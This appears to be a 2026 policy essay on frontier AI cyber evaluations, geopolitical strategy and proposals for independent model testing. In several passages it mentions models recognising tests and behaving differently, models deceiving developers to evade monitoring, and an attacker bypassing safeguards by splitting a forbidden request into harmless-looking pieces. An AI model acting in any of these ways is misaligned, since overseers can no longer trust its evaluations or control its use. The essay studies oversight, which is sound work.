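Anthropic sells the model, so tests by outsiders are more credible. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, gave it exercises in which a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model had a 73 percent success rate on expert-level exercises. No model could complete an exercise at that level before April 2025.

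AISI also built a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. But the network had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but that nobody could yet be sure whether it could attack well-defended ones.

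AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, previously unsolved simulation in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the corporate network simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to distinguish three successes from six with any confidence. Even so, the results suggest that a second company had come close to Anthropic's level and that Anthropic's caution alone could not keep the ability scarce.

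Skeptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that GPT-5.5's release had not led to a catastrophe, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* recounts. Through the summer, attacks did seem to lag behind the warnings. As late as November 3, British officials saw software makers fixing flaws at extraordinary rates but no matching rise in exploitation, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

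The assessment had changed three weeks later, when Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It also found that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were "new or novel", and that their tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The NCSC attributed this largely to widely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access.

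This finding weakens the case for controlling only frontier models. A rule about who may use next year's best model doesn't restrict weights that anyone can already download. But an attack can matter to national security even if it isn't novel. If old methods become cheap enough to use against every poorly maintained system at once, the damage could be enormous.

On December 1 the NCSC issued a stronger warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Two models had solved AISI's hardest simulation, which contained no deliberately planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. This is compatible with the November finding, which was about what criminals were doing rather than what the best models could do in a test. The rapid fall in AI prices suggests that criminals will soon have the better models' abilities.

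Cyber capability clearly meets the importance and externality criteria. Whether it meets the nationalization criterion depends on how people use it. A flaw known only to one country's spies gives that country an advantage, whereas a patch protects everyone who runs the software, including rivals. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that the developers of the Linux kernel alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. Much of the benefit of finding those vulnerabilities goes to the whole world.

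Amodei's foreign policy depends on AI giving one state an advantage over another, since denying a technology to a rival makes little sense otherwise. His proposals for testing and blocking models would be justified even without that advantage, just as governments inspect airliners because crashes can kill people, whether or not the aircraft give any state an edge.

### Amodei's coalition of democracies

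Amodei's foreign policy starts with the "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He imagines 100 million of them and assigns 10 million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research, intelligence and general science, with 50 million to spare. A state with such a workforce would outthink any rival in every field at once, which would make AI the dominant source of military and economic power. He compares a country with powerful AI facing one that is three years behind to World War II Marines facing medieval swordsmen.

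Amodei then argues that it matters who gets powerful AI first, because an autocracy could use it to watch and control its population so thoroughly that nobody could ever remove the regime. He concludes that the most powerful countries need to be democracies, or at least need strong protections against such repression.

He therefore proposes a coalition whose members would share chips and chipmaking equipment and deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate safety rules so that companies could meet compatible standards. They would also defend one another with AI-equipped drones, cyberdefenses and shared intelligence, and share the economic benefits, for instance by harmonizing medical approvals so that new drugs reach patients sooner. Countries that are not natural allies could join by meeting the coalition's standards, and ideally the whole world would eventually join.

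The weakest step in the argument is from intelligence to power. Ten million brilliant drone designers would still need factories, motors and test ranges, and they could spend much of their time waiting for parts. Amodei gives no estimate of how quickly a country could turn better ideas into better equipment. The Marines comparison also assumes a three-year lead, and nobody has shown that democracies could gain and keep one.

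### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals would never allow such a lead. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They call their scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

1. A state close to superintelligence threatens its rivals' survival. If it keeps control of the system, it may dominate them. If it loses control, everyone is in danger.
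2. Rivals would therefore rather disable the project than wait to see how it turns out.
3. They can do so fairly easily, because large data centers are exposed and depend on power, cooling and trustworthy staff. Burying one would add years and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. Every government can work this out, so none will make an open bid for an AI monopoly.

The possible responses escalate from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centers and, finally, wider hostilities. To keep a crisis from escalating, Hendrycks and his coauthors want states to make clear what would provoke them, build data centers far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service. Deterrence is one of three parts of their strategy. In the other two, states would keep chips and dangerous models away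 from terrorists, and strengthen themselves by adopting AI and making chips at home.

Deterring rivals by threatening to sabotage their AI projects has a serious timing problem. Under nuclear deterrence, a country retaliates after an unmistakable attack. With sabotage, it would have to strike first, based on a judgment about what a rival's project might become. Researchers with access to published data already disagree about whether AI progress has accelerated, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know less. A country that acts too early may start a conflict over nothing, and if it acts too late, the sabotage may no longer work.

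Deterrence also requires each side to know that the other is ready to act, but covert sabotage works best when the victim blames a software bug. Sabotage also may not stop a determined state. Hendrycks and colleagues compare such sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, but Iran went on enriching uranium afterward.

If the scheme did work, it would undermine Amodei's plan. A coalition that gained a three-year lead over China by denying it chips would be in the position that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect China to attack. Amodei could answer that a lead used defensively need not look like a bid for domination, but Beijing would have to believe that the coalition's aims were defensive.

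### Power through diffusion

A country can also develop a technology first and gain little from it. The German navy began work on radar in the early 1930s but did not tell the air force. When British bombers attacked two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected them, but no fighters took off. Britain started with less advanced equipment but gained far more from radar by connecting its stations to its fighter squadrons.

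Ding and Dafoe consider AI's spread through the economy the main reason it is strategic. AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, that can raise output in almost every industry. A country's long-run power depends on the productivity of its whole economy, which rises when ordinary firms and public services learn to use a technology well. That requires training, standards and complementary inventions. Ding and Dafoe, like Narayanan and Kapoor, expect AI's spread to take decades.

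Ding developed the argument in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Germany led the world in chemical science in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economic power. It did more to spread machine-based manufacturing, helped by a broad supply of engineers. For AI, this history suggests that training many competent users matters more than competing to own the best model.

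Ding and Amodei disagree mainly about whether AI's impact will depend on people and institutions adapting to it. If AI systems can redesign workflows, write the connecting software and train staff, adaptation may take years instead of decades. Otherwise, a long lead in models will bring surprisingly little advantage. So far, the gap between AI's performance on benchmarks and in everyday work supports Ding's view, while cyberattacks, which require only a few users, support Amodei's.

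Someone who expects power to come from the spread of AI through the economy will want cheap, wide access to good models at home and will worry about rules that slow ordinary adoption. That person could still support withholding a particular model until defenders had patched the security flaws it found.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Amodei writes that AI will reshape geopolitics "like nuclear weapons, but potentially even more so". *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, compares chips to uranium, the physical input that governments can count and withhold. The nuclear comparison fits chips much better than model weights.

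| | Nuclear material | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Ore is common, but enrichment is slow and expensive | Few companies can make the best ones | Scarce only while secret |
| Detectability | Inspectors can weigh and measure it | Large data centers are visible, but their work is not | A file with no physical signature |
| Copying | Impossible | Requires an advanced factory | Almost free |
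| Civilian use | Most reactors use fuel far below weapons grade | The same chips serve both uses | The same model serves both uses |

Early in the nuclear age, the United States and Britain tried to buy up the world's uranium ore because they thought it was rare. It turned out to be plentiful in many countries, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. The bottleneck was turning ore into weapons material. Chip factories are more like enrichment plants than uranium mines, so controlling them is more promising than trying to corner the ore supply was.

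The number of chips a country needs to train a dangerous AI model is less stable than the amount of plutonium it needs for a bomb. Physics limits how far better engineering can reduce the plutonium required. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites estimates that training a model to GPT-3's level cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 in 2022. A stock of chips too small to train a dangerous model this year may be large enough in a few years.

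AI models differ most from nuclear material in that they can be copied. Stealing plutonium leaves a shortfall in the inventory, but a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place, so the owner may never know. Inspectors could in principle count the chips in a country, but they could not certify that it had no copies of a given model file.

Civilian uses are also harder to separate from dangerous ones in AI than in nuclear technology. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to about 5 percent or less, while weapons typically need around 90 percent, so inspectors can check the enrichment level. But a model that can repair a hospital's software may also be able to break into it. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests and screen its users, but neither safeguard removes the underlying ability, and anyone who holds the weights can try to remove the refusals.

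Governments can apply measures from nuclear policy to chips and data centers, such as licensing dangerous exports, guarding facilities and inspecting large sites. Once a model is published, no government can recover every copy, so governments need to exercise any control they want over weights before the weights leave the developer.

### Does a race leave room for regulation?

People who accept that AI is strategic often conclude that safety rules are dispensable. Gilad Abiri, a law professor, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and identifies three assumptions behind it. The first is that an early lead will last. The second is that rules cause delays large enough to affect the race. (Abiri calls this the "low-drag" assumption, even though it means that regulation causes a lot of drag.) The third is that reaching the frontier first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away.

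Abiri disputes that a lead in AI would last, citing Stanford's AI Index, which found that the gap between the top American and Chinese models shrank from 9.26 percent in January 2024 to 1.70 percent in February 2025. The figures are old by AI standards, and a small gap in test scores can hide a large difference on difficult tasks. But ideas, staff and open models move between countries, and companies can learn from one another's products. A stronger objection to Abiri's argument is that even a short lead could matter if AI speeds up AI research, since an advantage of a few months might then compound. This is more plausible now than when Abiri wrote, but it would also make an accident during those months more dangerous.

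Abiri's evidence on delay is weaker. In a pilot of a risk framework from the US standards agency NIST, 67 percent of participating companies said it had streamlined their reviews. But the framework is voluntary, so we can learn little from it about a regulator that can forbid a release. Abiri also notes that European AI investment grew 80 percent in 2024 despite the AI Act, but hardly any of the Act's duties applied that year.

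In the essay's Chinese example, regulators held back Baidu's ERNIE-Bot for about six months while they completed a security assessment. This shows that Chinese developers do work under rules, and that rules can cause real delay. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, six months is 1.7 doublings, or about a threefold change in the time horizon. American drug approval is a more hopeful example. Median review times fell from 26.6 months before 1992 to 9.9 months by 2012. By then Congress had let the regulator charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, so how long a safety review takes depends partly on what a government spends on it.

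The third assumption is the weakest. Leading the AI race doesn't protect a country from misuse of its own companies' models, or from losing control of one. If a rival steals the weights or catches up within months, the leader has also helped to create the threat it feared. Abiri applies this argument to disinformation and cyberattacks now, biological weapons later and uncontrollable AI after that. Being first may still be valuable, but a government has to weigh the new risks against the advantage, which people who argue for deregulation on security grounds rarely do.

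Amodei wants binding safety rules as well as a lead over China, so most of this criticism does not apply to him. The objection about durability still does, because if leads last only months, denying China chips has to achieve a great deal before the coalition can rely on its advantage.

### Racing, or agreeing to stop

A coalition that promises to deny its rivals an essential technology gives them a strong reason to build their own. Each side then cites the other's progress as a reason not to slow down. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that leaders who fear defeat might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, where the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

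Amodei answers that the coalition would stay open to new members and that each member would keep authority over its own affairs. That may persuade a hesitant neutral country, but it is unlikely to persuade the Chinese government, because members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt civil-liberties safeguards. Beijing could see an invitation on those terms as much like a demand for political change. Supporters of denial can reply that China would pursue advanced AI anyway and that slowing it down gives the coalition more time for safety work, but this reply holds only if the coalition uses the time for that work.

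Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, so no country can win the race to build one. They want the major powers to agree to an international treaty halting development, with governments monitoring advanced chips and prepared to enforce the ban.

*Superintelligence Strategy* dismisses a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it and because, without verification, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. This is a strong objection to a voluntary pause, but it applies less to an enforced treaty. Such a treaty would have much in common with deterrence by sabotage, since both require governments to know where the chips are, recognize a forbidden project and be willing to disable it. A treaty would add agreed limits and inspections, which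 could reduce the danger of a mistaken attack. However, it would be difficult to get Washington and Beijing to sign one while each hopes to win, and the harm that would change their minds may come too late.

### The danger of a stronger state

Once a government treats a technology as a matter of national security, it can claim more secrecy and discretion, and officials may find it easier to resist outside scrutiny. Amodei accepts that AI makes this more dangerous. For example, soldiers can refuse an unlawful order, but an automated drone force might carry it out. He thinks AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies.

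He proposes four limits on the state. Autonomous weapons should be subject to courts, legislation and senior human officers. Governments should not use fully autonomous weapons against their own people. Congress should close the loophole that lets agencies buy Americans' personal data from companies and analyze it in bulk. Anyone facing adverse government action, such as a prosecution or a regulatory case, should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses in that case. He also wants the power to block models limited to four named risks and protected against political favoritism.

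These limits would help, but the coalition would be expanding military AI and intelligence sharing at the same time. Courts and legislators would have to supervise programs that officials have good reasons to keep secret. Amodei gives little detail on how they would do so.

The proposed right to equal AI would also be hard to combine with restricted release. If the government let its investigators use a model it considers too dangerous for the public, it would have to give a defendant's lawyers the same model, find them an equally capable one, or bar the investigators from using theirs in the case. If security officials could waive this requirement whenever they chose, it would protect people least against the most powerful systems.

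## Independent testing of frontier models

A government that wants to control a dangerous model before its weights leave the developer must first find out what the model can do, and most of the people who know work for the developer. In June 2026, two companies published plans for outside checks, written mainly for the federal government. OpenAI released *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) on June 2, and Anthropic (2026) released its *Advanced AI Framework* on June 10, alongside Amodei's essay. The plans have much in common, including published safety policies, incident reports and whistleblower protection, but they differ on when outside testers get access to a model and what happens if the testers run late.

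### Which developers and which risks

Anthropic's financial thresholds are $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending, so a laboratory that earned $400 million and spent $900 million would be exempt no matter how far its models exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. OpenAI gives no figures and leaves Congress to decide which models are the most capable.

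Developers would test for each of the four risks on Anthropic's list, and the methods vary. For biology, evaluators can give one group of volunteers a model and another group only the internet, then compare how far each gets with a laboratory task. For cyber operations, they build practice networks like the ones AISI used to test Claude Mythos Preview. To look for early signs of loss of control, they put a model in staged situations where it could deceive its developer or sabotage its work. Automated research is harder to test because it depends on the whole company, including its staff and computers, as much as on the model. OpenAI's list is similar but adds chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

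Both lists omit most of what ordinary AI regulation covers. Anthropic recommends a definition of catastrophe in line with California's SB 53, whose threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology critique that borrows the title of OpenAI's plan, Khan (2026) notes that OpenAI's idea of safety leaves out privacy, fraud, discrimination and job loss. Khan considers the narrow scope defensible, because it covers the worst outcomes, but also convenient for companies that sell AI products.

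### What the public would see

Under Anthropic's plan, a covered developer would publish a safety framework explaining how it evaluates risks and decides whether to release a model. It would publish a system card (similar to a model card) whenever it released a markedly more capable model or one with markedly weaker safeguards. Every six months it would also publish a risk report on its public models and any substantially riskier ones it used only in-house.

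Under Anthropic's framework, the developer would have 15 days to tell the government about a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, to evade monitoring. That is a long time after a theft, given that the federal cyber reporting law of 2022 gives companies 72 hours. SB 53 also allows 15 days in most cases, but only 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Anthropic's framework has no shorter deadline for such emergencies.

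Developers could redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. Anthropic sets a demanding standard for the public version, which is that a reader should reach about the same conclusion on the level of risk as someone who has seen everything.

One of Anthropic's reports shows how hard it is to tell whether a company has met this standard. In August the company publicly reported that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version put the speedup at just below a factor of two in its central estimate and called a factor above two plausible. METR read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The two versions are consistent, but many readers of the public one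 would have pictured a number well below two, and only an outsider who had seen both could correct them.

OpenAI also proposes that developers publish safety frameworks and reports, and hire an outside auditor once a year. Khan points out that the developer would write both the framework and the report and choose what to withhold, while the auditor would check only whether the developer had followed its own framework. A regulator with confidential, unredacted copies could at least see whether the omissions mattered.

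### Who would do the testing

Anthropic's proposal relies mainly on private evaluators. Within six months of the law's enactment, each covered developer would have to start engaging at least one evaluator, which would see the unredacted risk report, work with the developer's most capable models and get reasonable answers to its questions. The evaluator would then publish a review covering the quality of the report's reasoning, the redactions, and any disagreement about the level of risk. The review could not reveal confidential information, but the developer could place no other restrictions on it.

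A company that chooses and pays its own inspector can shop for a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the credit rating agencies that graded their mortgage securities, and could switch agencies if they disliked a grade. Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigor of their published reasoning, and assign the best ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. A common fund could pay the evaluators.

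There is good experimental evidence that auditors report more truthfully when they are independently assigned, centrally paid, and rechecked. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, studied 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where each plant normally hired its own pollution auditor. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal standard, and their plants then polluted less. The inspectors could recheck a reading by measuring the same chimney again, but there is no equally settled way to recheck a judgment that a model is unlikely to escape human control.

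Random assignment may also be politically difficult to adopt. After the financial crisis, Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study it for credit ratings, but the commission never adopted it.

OpenAI gives the central role to CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI evaluation center. Once it had enough staff and expertise, CAISI would test the most capable models before public release. It would also certify private organizations to periodically assess areas such as security and self-improvement. Khan questions the need for these private assessors. The federal government uses accredited private firms to check the security of cloud services because there are too many services for officials to check themselves. There are only about five frontier developers, so government staff could assess all of them, and might start sooner and stay more independent than private assessors. Anthropic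 also thinks a government evaluator could eventually replace the private ones.

### One model under both plans

Suppose a company well above Anthropic's thresholds publishes a risk report on February 1 and finishes training a new model a month later. On March 10 its researchers start using the model in their own work, and the company plans a public release for June 1. The model is very good at breaking into computer networks. Its safeguards stop most, but not all, harmful requests.

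Under Anthropic's plan, the company tests the model itself and publishes a system card at release. The outside evaluator reviews the latest risk report, but that report came out before the model existed. The next one is due on August 1, so the first published outside judgment could arrive more than two months after the release and nearly five months after the company began using the model. An evaluator might well examine the model sooner, because Anthropic wants developers to engage evaluators regularly. But the framework doesn't require the evaluator to finish before release, which is surprising given how much Amodei's essay relies on the example of aviation.

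Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI gets the model before the public does, and Congress sets the deadline. Suppose the deadline is 45 days and the company submits the model on April 15. CAISI discovers that an attacker can bypass the safeguards by splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, and it recommends a fix. The company may decline, but it has to publish the finding and its response. It can then release the model on June 1 as planned.

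If two of the company's rivals submitted models in the same week and CAISI cannot finish by May 30, the company may release its model without penalty, and there is no finding to publish. Khan concludes that the "mandatory" evaluation is closer to an advisory one, and is least binding when CAISI is busiest. Khan would replace the automatic permission with a time-limited extension.

Anthropic's plan has the opposite default. A developer would be in violation, and the agency could seek a penalty, if an evaluation was missing, if the evaluator had too little time or access, or if the evaluation found significant catastrophic risk. A shortage of evaluators would therefore expose developers to penalties and give them a reason to help end it, whereas under OpenAI's plan the public would bear the risk. Congress could also combine the better parts of the two plans by having CAISI test before release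 and giving it a short extension when it needs one.

In September, OpenAI went further and called on Congress to pass mandatory rules that include "pre-deployment evaluation gates", according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). The word "gates" suggests that models would have to pass these evaluations, which the June blueprint did not require.

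The order in which Congress enacts the parts also matters. OpenAI wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks. Preemption can take effect the day a president signs a bill, but CAISI would need years to develop its tests. Khan warns that SB 53 could stop applying before the federal system works.

### Evaluators already at work

Developers already submit to some of this testing voluntarily. CAISI and Britain's AISI evaluate models before release, and companies also invite private groups to test them. OpenAI had outsiders test GPT-5 on long autonomous tasks, deception and evasion of oversight, planning laboratory work, and cyberattacks.

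Early in 2026, METR ran a broader assessment of whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text the models write while working through a problem. METR reported in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

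An evaluator without legal powers can still get a company to change a report. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and judged that this part did not adequately support its conclusion. For its review, METR read five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public and a draft of an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic prepared changes, and METR published an updated review to account for them.

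Until recently, most outside testers saw only a finished model shortly before release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI, gives three reasons why this is not enough. A company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. And models can often detect when they are being tested. Apollo adds that tests of the final model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

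After details of that attack came out, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both promised in September to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic has gone further toward keeping the promise, announcing such access for a team from METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The six METR employees have desks and company equipment and can use Anthropic's internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require narrow redactions.

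Two months after Altman's promise, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms of the agreements vary.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under the disclosure rules quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish anything based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

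Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will spend six weeks, unpaid, reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behavior. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the limits of the review. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and may ask for redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

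METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which analyzes the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

None of this amounts to an employee's access, as Transluce states. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. This is a serious restriction, because investigators learn what to ask about next by talking to colleagues. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

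Even when testers have good access, the public may learn little. Anthropic, for example, heavily redacted METR's October assessment on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers speed up. METR had the right to disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. Readers can therefore judge how much they are relying on METR's word, but they can't check whether its findings are right.

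A committee of the British House of Commons asked about the missing material. On December 4 White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, replied that the company could not provide it, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". A legislature that relied on such a report would be trusting a private group's summary of evidence that a private company had chosen to withhold. A statute could require the company to give a regulator a confidential copy, but under a voluntary arrangement the company decides whether to do so.

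### What testing cannot yet do

Khan finds that there is no accepted way to measure two of the main risks on OpenAI's list, loss of control and self-improvement. OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop the methods with the frontier developers. The companies have most of the expertise, but whoever writes the test for dangerous self-improvement decides in practice what counts as dangerous, even if the statute is neutral. Khan suggests that CAISI publish its methods, have independent experts validate them, and keep the final say over the text.

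Tests can also mislead when a model recognizes them and behaves differently. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and switched on full pollution controls only then. University researchers had noticed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. An AI model can learn to behave differently under test without anyone planning it, because developers train models partly on how well they do in artificial situations. Evaluators can do the equivalent of a road test by studying records of the model's ordinary work, but they usually need access inside the company to see those records.

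There are also very few evaluators. Suppose five developers each release four models a year that need testing, and each test takes one team 60 days. One team could then do about six tests a year, so CAISI would need at least four teams, and more if developers released models at the same time. The example is invented, but it shows why OpenAI's deadline rule matters so much.

Khan estimates that an early House bill implies roughly $100 million a year for CAISI, and expects expert staff and secure computers to be the main constraints, because running tests is much cheaper than training models. Most of the people CAISI needs have worked at frontier companies, where the pay is far better, and many could go back. Cooling-off periods would help, but they would also shrink the pool of recruits.

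Private funding may soon exceed this. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, or at least $200 million a year each, which is twice Khan's figure for the public evaluator. If the best-funded evaluator depends on a partnership with a company it evaluates, the case for a common fund is stronger.

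Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, partly because Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time. Personal ties are also a problem. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a building that also houses some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the standards that govern financial auditors. METR's published disagreements with Anthropic suggest that it doesn't simply defer to the company, but the structural problem remains because Anthropic would be free to replace a troublesome evaluator with a friendlier one.

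### The comparison with aircraft

Amodei's model for testing is aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner design before airlines can fly it, and flying is now very safe. But aircraft certification rests on knowledge that nobody has about AI. The FAA expects the chance of a catastrophic failure to be about one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers measure how often parts fail and combine the results, so manufacturers don't have to fly a billion hours to prove this. For example, if a plane can fly on either of two independent systems, and each fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion.

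Evaluators have to sample a language model's behavior because it has no parts with known failure rates. If a model passes n independent trials without a failure, the "rule of three" gives 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 clean trials, the rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, which would mean 30,000 failures a day for a service that handles 100 million requests a day. Even this bound assumes that the trials resemble ordinary use and that the model behaves the same way in both, so it doesn't cover attackers, who deliberately send requests unlike those in ordinary use.

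Unlike an airliner sitting in the factory, an AI model can do damage while only its developer is using it. Certifying a new airliner often takes five years or more, and the design then stays in service for decades, whereas AI developers release new models every few months.

Aviation also shows the risk of a regulator depending on a company's expertise. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed within five months, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and the FAA then grounded the model for 20 months. The FAA had decades of experience by then, whereas CAISI would start out much more dependent on the companies it evaluates.

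The parts of aviation safety that would transfer most easily to AI come after certification. Airlines report faults, independent investigators publish the causes of accidents, and the regulator orders changes to every aircraft of the same type. Incident reporting for AI could work similarly, at least for hosted models that the developer can still alter.

### Rules written by the companies they would cover

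Large developers have drafted so much of this that critics suspect them of designing rules to suit themselves. *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026) calls Anthropic's October draft bill "remarkably self-serving". *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) points out that big American companies are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial lead.

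Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the big developers' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Khan reads OpenAI's call for "legal certainty" about sharing safety information as a similar request. Companies already share data on cyberattacks under legal protection. Letting them also agree on when to release models could weaken competition and keep newcomers out, so any exemption would have to be narrow.

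The cost of testing could also protect incumbents. Khan compares OpenAI's audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up would reach just as it became a serious competitor. The size of the burden depends on where the threshold is set and who pays, and OpenAI specifies neither.

Anthropic's thresholds address this fairly well. If evaluation and reporting cost $10 million a year, which is only a guess, a company at the $1 billion spending threshold would spend 1 percent of its research budget on them. Smaller companies would pay nothing. A common fund could reduce the burden further if each developer contributed in proportion to its AI revenue, although Anthropic does not propose a formula. However, an exempt developer might build a dangerous model cheaply, a gap that a threshold based on capability could close.

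The thresholds help large developers of open-weight models less. Anthropic wants a model's risk judged as deployed, with its safeguards in place. A hosted model might pass because its developer monitors users and blocks attacks, while an open-weight model with the same dangerous ability would fail because anyone who downloads it can try to remove the safeguards. This favors companies that keep their weights secret, including Anthropic, but it also reflects a real difference in danger.

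Incident reporting reveals little about the use of models whose weights have been published. As Khan observes, the developer cannot see what people do with the weights, so it will have few incidents to report.

OpenAI would also bar federal agencies from using frontier models that had not gone through a recognized safety evaluation. Khan thinks this might limit the government to a short list of established suppliers. CAISI could prevent that by testing open models at public expense. In 2025 it downloaded the weights of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and published an evaluation of them. Open models are in this respect the easiest for outsiders to test, because an evaluator does not need the developer's permission.

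## Executive action in place of statute

Testing can show officials that a model is dangerous, but no federal statute lets them forbid its release. In June 2026 the Trump administration tried two executive actions instead. On June 2 the president signed an order inviting developers to show the government their models early. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export law to force two of the most capable models off the market.

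### The June 2 order

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the text of Executive Order 14409, in which President Trump gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified set of benchmarks for measuring a model's ability in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models scored high enough to count as "covered frontier models".

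The other was a voluntary framework. A developer could ask whether a model still in development qualified, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners", such as companies running critical infrastructure, to get it early. The 30 days come before those partners get the model, so the public might wait longer. A rejected May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

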